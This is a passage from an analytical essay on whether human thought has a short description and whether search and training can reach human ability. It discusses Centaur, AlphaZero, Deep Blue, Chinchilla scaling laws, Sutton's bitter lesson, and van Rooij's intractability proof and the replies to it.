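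Critics have challenged both Centaur's predictions and what they are supposed to mean. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur did especially well, and it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they replaced the instructions with one to always answer J, Centaur again beat the specialised models by predicting what people had done under the original instructions. Even when they deleted everything except the past choices, Centaur beat those models on two of the tasks.

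The test that removed the instructions is weak evidence against Centaur, since the rest of the text often reveals the task. The test that ordered it to answer J is stronger evidence, because a person would have obeyed. Centaur predicted better with the full text, so the instructions had some effect on its predictions. But Liu and Ding conclude that much of its success comes from statistical patterns in the answers, such as how often people repeat an answer.

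Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. Musslick (2025) points out that a model can score well when it is given the person's previous choices, yet go wrong when it has only its own. Binz and colleagues let Centaur run on its own in three tasks and found that its behaviour resembled people's, but Musslick found that it fell short of reproducing human behaviour.

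According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Their paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human thought, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

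Centaur's size matters more to the question of simplicity than this dispute does. Binz and colleagues stored the base model at 4 bits per weight, or 280 billion bits in total, almost 50 times the capacity of the human genome. So even if Centaur predicted everyone perfectly, it would show only that one very long description covers many experiments, not that human behaviour has a short description.

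### Comparing and deriving models of thought

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to everyday reasoning. It tested 50 AI models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments from 100 papers on common sense, including how people judge blame, physical events and other people's intentions. The best models accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers on text and 43% on video. Answers from one half of the human participants accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the other half's, so most of the gap between models and people isn't due to noise in the human answers.

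Newer and larger models gave answers more like people's, but this resemblance grew much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding. This doesn't show that they were slow to reach human ability, because many of the questions, such as who is most to blame for an accident, have no correct answer. A system can also surpass people at a task without making their mistakes or sharing their intuitions.

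In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs that could explain individual mistakes on puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solved the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer.

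This worked for 49% of the wrong answers, after the researchers set aside those that looked like slips. The programs were usually shorter than the correct ones and differed from them by about three lines on average. In one puzzle, the right approach was to try eight rotations and reflections and pick the one that matched some scattered cells. Many people seem to have flipped or turned the picture without searching for the match.

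These results support Simon better than Centaur does, because the programs are short enough to read. But the programs leave half of the mistakes unexplained, and they are short partly because they use a special language with ready-made commands for things like rotating a grid. Several different programs also often gave the same wrong answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one, if any, the person had in mind. LeGris and colleagues accept that their programs don't describe how people arrived at their rules.

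### From prediction to process

A short model that predicts well limits how complicated the recorded behaviour can be, at that level of accuracy and under those conditions, but the mind that produced the behaviour could be more complicated. For example, the prediction that a commuter will take the 8:15 train may be right on 19 working days out of 20. It would still be a poor theory of the commuter, because on the day the line is closed she relies on abilities she didn't need on the other 19.

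In laboratory tasks, the experimenter chooses the options, cues and scoring in advance, and feedback usually comes within seconds. An inventor, by contrast, has to think of an option that isn't on anyone's list. A scientist has to decide which question is worth years of work, and a leader may have to persuade people to want something new, with no similar cases from which to estimate a model's weights. One study of managers measured how well psychologists could pick them, which is a different task from managing. Results showing that simple models predict or outperform human judgement apply much more directly to work that consists of many similar decisions, such as screening applicants or approving loans. In one comparison, 43 loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms by whether they would go bankrupt, while a rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly.

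Researchers have only begun to study less structured kinds of thinking in the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used papers by 217 AI researchers to test whether language models could approach a new topic as a particular researcher had. Showing Llama 3.1 the researcher's work on earlier topics made almost no difference to how closely it matched their way of framing the problem (3.02 out of 5 with the earlier work, 3.03 without). This is weak evidence about how complicated research is, because another language model did the scoring and the introduction to a published paper is a tidied account of how its author thought. But it does suggest that a scientist's way of choosing problems is harder to extract from a record than a preference between four buttons.

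## Building ability by search and training, without a theory of intelligence

Engineers can sometimes produce a skill that nobody has explained, including the psychologists who look for short rules behind people's choices. The fourth premise of the argument is that engineers can do this for human ability in general. Chess is the best-documented early example, because people had strong views about what a machine would need to win.

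### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that only "programs of general intelligence" could do so, and that they would be as moody as people and might turn down a game to talk about poetry. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, has written that Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had convinced him of this. Experiments showed that expert players choose moves mainly by recognising familiar kinds of position, while programs looked ahead through huge numbers of moves. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to recognise such patterns.

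Deep Blue won in 1997 by looking ahead. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each one, its own replies to those, and so on. It then scores the positions at the end of each line and assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for it. Suppose one move leads to a position worth +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −5, so the program plays the second, which leads to 0 at worst.

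In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how they built the chess machine of that name at IBM. In the longer searches of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, its 480 chess chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A three-minute search typically covered every line of play to about six moves by each side, and some lines much further.

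The machine also contained much human chess knowledge. Its scoring function could detect about 8,000 features of a position, such as pawns that shelter the king, and the team wrote and tuned most of them by hand. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions. The program could also use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games and tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces.

Kasparov had won an earlier match against Deep Blue in 1996. After that match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue had already disproved Hofstadter's prediction, since it could beat almost anyone using "the narrowest possible principles". It couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game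 and working out where the machine was weak.

Before the rematch with Kasparov, the IBM team studied Deep Blue's losses, played test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and added features to correct the faults they found. Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Its makers supplied the general intelligence it lacked. They understood both chess and every part of the program, but they did not need a theory of how Kasparov thought.

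### What AlphaZero learned by playing itself

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did without almost all of that chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game, a general search method and a neural network with random weights. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Training repeats a short cycle:

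1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and the next game uses the new weights.

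The quantity that training reduces is:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. If the network forecast 0.2 for a side that went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast for such positions. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search settled on it 60% of the time, training raises that probability. Looking ahead usually improves on the network's first guess, which gives the network slightly better moves to copy.

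After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program built on human knowledge. The four-hour figure understates the computation involved, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own.

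With the same settings, the method produced a program that beat the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess) by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. It also worked for Go, a game for which no one had managed to write good rules of thumb. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

Hearst was therefore partly right. AlphaZero plays well because its network recognises promising positions, much as he thought a strong player must. But nobody had to program the patterns, and recognising them took no general intelligence. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

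AlphaZero's skill also has a short description. Everything it learned followed from the rules, the training program and some random numbers, which a few lines of code can generate. Given enough computation, a short program could therefore print its final weights, however intricate they look. This is possible because chess, unlike most human work, has rules that define the whole activity, so a computer can play millions of games without a board and always determine who won.

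### How developers make a language model

A language model gets most of its information from text. Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next:

error = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

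Suppose the passage is "She filled the kettle to make some" and the next word is "tea". If the network gives "tea" a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61, and if it raises that probability to 25%, the error falls to 1.39.

The weight update follows the same rule as in a network with a single weight. Backpropagation works back from the error through the layers and calculates how the error would change with each of the billions of weights. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This makes "tea" a little more likely after that passage and also changes the predictions for other passages, because they all use the same weights. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild points out in *The New Associationism* (2026) that nobody has to label the examples, since the text supplies the right answers. People were surprised by how many abilities came from training on this one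 task, including translation, summarizing and conversation.

Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For coding tasks, the program runs the code. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model which steps to take. If rechecking earlier steps tends to produce right answers, the model will do it more often.

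The checking program serves the same purpose as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. But the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A model that solves the problem once in a million tries will almost certainly fail all 50, leaving no success for training to reinforce. Learning from human text first makes the model succeed often enough on many problems for the method to work.

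| System | What people supplied | What search or training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Search method, about 8,000 scoring features, most of their weights, opening moves | The choice of move in each position |
| AlphaZero | Rules, search method, network design, training rule | Everything it knew about good play |
| Language model | Network design, training rule, text, tasks and ways of checking answers | The weights, and with them its facts, concepts and ways of reasoning |

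*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes models like ChatGPT as "grown". People can inspect Deep Blue's code and see what each piece does, but a grown model may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network.

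### A formula for the error

Developers can estimate one result of training before they pay for it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. The second term is the error from too few weights, and the third is the error from too little training data. The 2022 estimates of the constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

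DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The smaller model should therefore predict text better, and it did. It also scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier advised using a tenfold increase in computation mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

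In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants. They recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original formula fitted these results badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the original paper had rounded the exponents. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

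The new constants give nearly the same error for Chinchilla, 1.97, but the part of it that more weights and text could remove shrinks from about 0.25 to about 0.16. Two formulas can therefore give similar errors for an existing model but different estimates of how much further the error could fall.

The 2022 paper also gave far too narrow a margin of error for how computation should be divided between weights and text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the margin should have been more than forty times wider. The main advice, to increase weights and text together, held up in both checks, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds despite sizable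 errors in the inputs.

The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in computation grew. The 2022 results also imply about 20 tokens per weight, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

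Even an accurate forecast of the error would not reveal which abilities a model will have. An error of 1.99 means the network typically gave the right token a probability of 13.6%, and an error of 1.94 means 14.4%. Nobody could have worked out from those percentages that the exam score would rise by seven points, or which subjects would improve. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, so it can't predict what reinforcement learning will add.

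### Evolution, the bitter lesson and prosaic AGI

In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people don't need to understand intelligence to create it, because natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer who understood it. Yudkowsky put much more weight on understanding in 2002, when he wanted AI researchers to work out the mind's many parts. Evolution does show that intelligence can arise without such a designer, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular search will succeed in a reasonable time. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and anyone considering this evidence would have to be on a planet where it had succeeded.

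Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. A researcher has roughly the same computing power throughout a project of a few years, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computers become fast enough for a method based on search or learning to overtake the program.

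Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a competition in the 1970s, programs based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other shapes, but neural networks that learned what to look for later did much better.

The history of chess supports Sutton less clearly. He attributes the 1997 victory to "massive, deep search", but Campbell and colleagues considered their complex scoring function just as critical and spent most of the time between the two matches improving it. AlphaZero is a better example because it won without the human knowledge. The vision networks also retain some human design. They use convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image, and Rothschild argues that training them would not be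 feasible without it. These cases therefore support building in some human design, but much less than experts expect.

Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and gave this as the reason to stop trying to write them down. He argued that programmers should build in only the methods that can discover such contents. He was recommending a learning algorithm with a short description and expecting what it learned to have a very long one.

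In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AGI" to AGI that developers build by scaling up techniques much like the ones they already have, without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. He presented it as only a possibility, and argued that safety researchers should therefore study existing techniques instead of waiting for a theory. Later developments have made the idea more plausible, since they relied on neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning, which all existed when he wrote. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, appeared only in 2017. It was an important new way to pass information between tokens, but it did not come from an explanation of human thought.

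### The new associationism

Rothschild argues from the same history that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has made a long-standing objection to associationism untenable. Associationism is the view that human thought is built from learned associations, like the one that led Pavlov's dogs to expect food at the sound of a bell. Many philosophers and psychologists gave it up in the twentieth century because it seemed too weak to explain reasoning or language. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why certain neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

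His main evidence is that gradient descent works in very different fields, once researchers find a suitable target for the network to predict. For text, the target is the next token. For pictures, developers add random noise to an image and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. For games, the network learns to predict how good a position will prove to be.

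Associationists had long held that a single gradual, error-driven process underlies many kinds of learning. A standard 1972 model of conditioning corrects its errors in almost the same way as a simple neural network. The equation psychologists use to update an option's value after each reward does too.

Rothschild defends only a modest version of the view. When a trained model works through a problem step by step, it is doing something much more like reasoning than conditioning, even though gradual training produced this ability. The networks also have elaborate structures that no associationist imagined. People might share one learning process and still be born with special expectations about numbers or other people.

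His conclusion also depends on AI systems being a useful model of human learning, which he leaves for psychologists and neuroscientists to settle. The argument therefore gives some support to the premise that one general way of learning accounts for most of what the brain does, because it shows that such a process is powerful enough, though not that the brain uses it.

Sutton disputes the comparison. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that animals never learn from labelled examples of what they should do. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. Rothschild answers that brains may create their own targets. A brain that predicts the next moment of experience finds out immediately whether it was right. Dopamine signals also track the difference between expected and actual reward, much like a learning method that Sutton helped develop.

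### How much language models borrow from people

Language models learn from text written by people who could already think, which is one objection to treating the models as a success of training. Web pages made up about 55% of Chinchilla's training text, books 30% and news 10%. Text like this is full of arguments, explanations and proofs, so a model trained on it does not have to invent them.

Sutton agrees with much of this objection. He told Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. He accepted that the models use massive computation, but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance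 of the bitter lesson.

Patel replied that imitation is a good place to start because it lets a model get some answers right. Reinforcement learning can then improve on them, as it did for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton responded that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from experience.

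Patel also argued that people depend on imitation. Citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he said that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Young people copy their elders, and the method improves over generations. Sutton agreed, but regarded imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that humans share with other animals.

In a later interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They succeeded because they could absorb the whole internet, but the internet is finite, and he thinks relying on it will eventually hold them back. He doesn't think synthetic data, which is training material that programs generate, can solve this, because any such program is tiny compared with the real world.

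Javed, Sutton's former student, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how such flight behaves before anyone could generate the right data, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers must keep correcting the simulators. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

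If a network learned to reason from billions of pages of human reasoning, its success reveals little about how complex that reasoning was. This dependence on human text matters less for predicting what machines will do. AlphaZero surpassed every human player without studying any human games, and in 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that the people whose work they had learned from had been unable to solve. In both cases, the results could be checked without relying on human opinion. Where no quick and reliable check exists, models still depend heavily on human examples and ratings, and Sutton's objection is strongest there. He doubts the current approach but does not doubt that machines can learn to do these things.

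### Whether craft knowledge amounts to a theory

Another objection is that engineers know far more than the phrase "without a theory" suggests. For example, developers lower the learning rate, the fraction of the slope by which each weight moves, during training on a schedule they set in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual training makes the finished model clearly worse.

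Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, which distorted their comparison of short and long training and contributed to their advice to favour larger models over more training text. Following that advice, developers built several very large models, including Gopher, that had far too little training for their size.

Rothschild adds that faster computers would have achieved little if researchers had not seen how to turn such different problems into prediction tasks. It took ingenuity, for example, to realise that a network could learn to draw by learning to predict noise. Some researchers want to replace this reliance on ingenuity with mathematics. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) describe current practice as largely trial and error. They propose that networks work by finding simple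 structure in complicated data and compressing it. They interpret the layers of a transformer as successive steps in that compression.

All this is knowledge about how to train networks. Brewers knew enough about temperature and timing to make good beer long before anyone discovered that yeast was alive. Likewise, an engineer can set a learning rate without knowing how the finished model will understand a joke. The objection does make the fourth premise more precise, because engineers have lacked a theory of thinking but have used other theory. It also means that progress may depend on further ideas about training, which nobody can schedule the way a company can order more chips.

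A theory of intelligence may still be possible. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that brains much like those that chipped stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, which suggests that some general principles were at work in both. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will need to understand such principles to make a superintelligence safe, even if they can build one without understanding them.

### Scientific reasoning

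Nobody has proved that search and training are enough for scientific reasoning. Rothschild notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with a lot of data. A network might predict a planet's path accurately without learning anything that would help it predict how an apple falls.

His example concerns networks that learn directly from observations. A language model can also propose an equation, write a program to test it against the data and try another if it fails, which is closer to what physicists do. Training improves the proposals, and testing eliminates those that don't fit the data. The failure of networks that learn directly from observations is therefore weak evidence against this approach. But success at games, text and mathematics doesn't guarantee success in science, and the scaling formula can't settle the question because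 it doesn't predict abilities.

Slow checking is a more practical difficulty. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day, so a model can learn from thousands of failures. A trial of a new drug may take years to produce a single result, which may not show which of several things went wrong. Better simulations could shorten the wait in some fields, but people would first have to understand those fields well enough to build the simulations.

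## Arguments that training cannot reach human ability

Some researchers think training faces worse obstacles than slow checking. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious argument, a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly make a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour. The researchers accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could think in principle, but they deny that engineers could find the right program in a realistic amount of time.

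### The learning problem and the proof

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with advantages that no real engineer has. The engineer can collect flawless records of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each record pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that meets this condition:

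Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the score random guessing would get. The number n is the length of a situation in bits, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose that in any given situation, two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If situations are n = 1,000 bits long and the program must beat guessing by 1/n, it has to succeed only 20.1% of the time. The engineer's method also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

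Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the problem is still intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time. In a polynomial-time method, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which. Its difficulty follows from a theorem by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these.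 The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some method, M, solves the engineer's problem in polynomial time.
2. Give M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M many times and test each program it finds on fresh strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor.
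5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts its hardness, so M cannot exist.

The contradiction depends on the assumption that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in NP, even if it may use random numbers and make occasional mistakes. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, which is still an open question.

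An AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect the proof. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, needs exponential time. The new method is faster, but its running time, given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is still far from polynomial. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider says the method also has no practical use, because he calculates that it tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

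### Whether the proof covers human behaviour

The main published reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024). He agrees that van Rooij and colleagues have shown a learning problem to be intractable, but denies that it is the one they describe. They introduce the problem with records that come from people, but their proof allows records from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Step 2 relies on this wider range of sources, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method might learn very well from human records but fail on those strings, in which case the contradiction would not arise.

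Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to other tasks. Its mathematics doesn't refer to cognition, so it would equally imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The proof establishes a worst-case result, that every fast learning method fails on some source of data. One such source is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Human behaviour has much more structure; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A special case can be far easier than the general problem. A computer can solve 3-SAT quickly, for example, if every condition in the puzzle involves only two variables instead of three.

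Van Rooij and colleagues consider only sources that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij thinks this restriction is significant. It rules out some sources that could not be an efficient brain, but it still allows sources that produce gibberish no person would write. The hard cases may therefore all lie outside human behaviour.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that scrambles its input. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the records include people's written working. If the records omit it, the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting a coded message without the key. He adds that the algorithms people actually carry out probably exist as computer code, which a machine could learn from directly.

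van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, and in a later article they again describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. Their original paper anticipates the objection that existing systems already seem human-like. They reply that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that success in very simple situations is compatible with the theorem. This is a fair defence against a result such as the network that predicted people's choices among four options, since that task was very simple. But it has a cost. If no success at a particular size can count against the theorem, then the theorem can't rule out success at the sizes that people actually deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that complexity theory is mainly about how fully general methods behave in the limit, and sets no practical bounds on what AI or people can do.

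Human beings are evidence against the broader claim that creating human-like minds is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures who speak. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Evolution didn't learn from records of human behaviour, so this doesn't directly contradict the theorem. Children come closer to contradicting it, because they learn to behave like people in a few years, largely from examples. They may manage this only because they are born with a tendency to look for the right patterns, but then a machine with a suitable tendency might manage it too. The design of neural networks already supplies such a tendency for images.

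Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Even if their proof were repaired, it would fall well short of showing that training cannot reach human ability, because it concerns resemblance to people rather than ability. If AlphaZero plays a winning move that no human would consider, the proof's formal definition counts the move as a failure.

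### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than van Rooij and colleagues. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human-level AI is impossible however long engineers spend on it. They regard the brain and nervous system as a complex system, and in their view nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever have human intelligence.

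Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its parts keep changing how they interact and its behaviour depends on its surroundings, which is different from having a long description. A pendulum is not complex in this sense. It always obeys one equation, so its past swings are a good guide to its future ones. Machine learning needs training examples that represent later cases, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that the past behaviour of a complex system can't provide them. Conversation is one of their main examples, because two people can change the topic, the purpose and even the meaning of their words as they talk.

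But a machine can outperform a system without modelling it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain, and a pocket calculator is better than any brain at arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess and arithmetic have fixed rules, and they accept that machines do well in such settings, so their argument is about open-ended work. Even there, a machine has to do the job well, not reproduce the brain of the person who used to do it. Good negotiators, for example, work without a mathematical model of the other side's nervous system.

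The 2019 paper *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* argued that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue in its full generality. That forecast has fared badly, since language models now hold conversations on almost any subject. It is still reasonable to make the weaker argument that a system trained on past data may fail when the world changes in a way those data don't represent. But this weakness is a matter of degree, and people have it too.

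### How much experience a learner needs

Machines need much more language than children do to become fluent. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, use 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child has heard by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the language model inside Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the comparison is:

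Llama 3.1: 15 × 10¹² tokens × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ words

Child: 10⁸ words

Ratio ≈ 110,000

For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 10,000. Somers's figure of a few million words for fluency gives a ratio above a million for Llama. The gap varies with the model and the child's age, but it is large however it is counted.

The gap extends beyond language. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) notes that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours and that people keep adapting throughout their lives. Current models need retraining on huge datasets to take in new information, and retraining can damage what a model learned earlier. A model trained on the fact that A is B may also fail to infer that B is A.

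Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on at most 100 million words. In 2023 the winning entry scored higher overall on the organisers' tests than a model trained on trillions of words. This shows that a machine can learn grammar from about as much text as a child's share of language. But the tests mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension, not knowledge or long reasoning, and the winning model went over the same text many times. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation generally scored higher, so computation seems to make up for some of the missing data. Pictures didn't help in this way, since no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models.

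In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on a real child's experience, using 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So a general learning method can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, though holding a conversation requires much more.

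The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wants to see a system that learns better than current ones from less data. This is a good test of a learning algorithm because it separates the quality of the method from the amount of training data. It is less useful for judging whether machines will exceed people, because a model trained on more text than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes may learn inefficiently and still hold more medical knowledge than any doctor.

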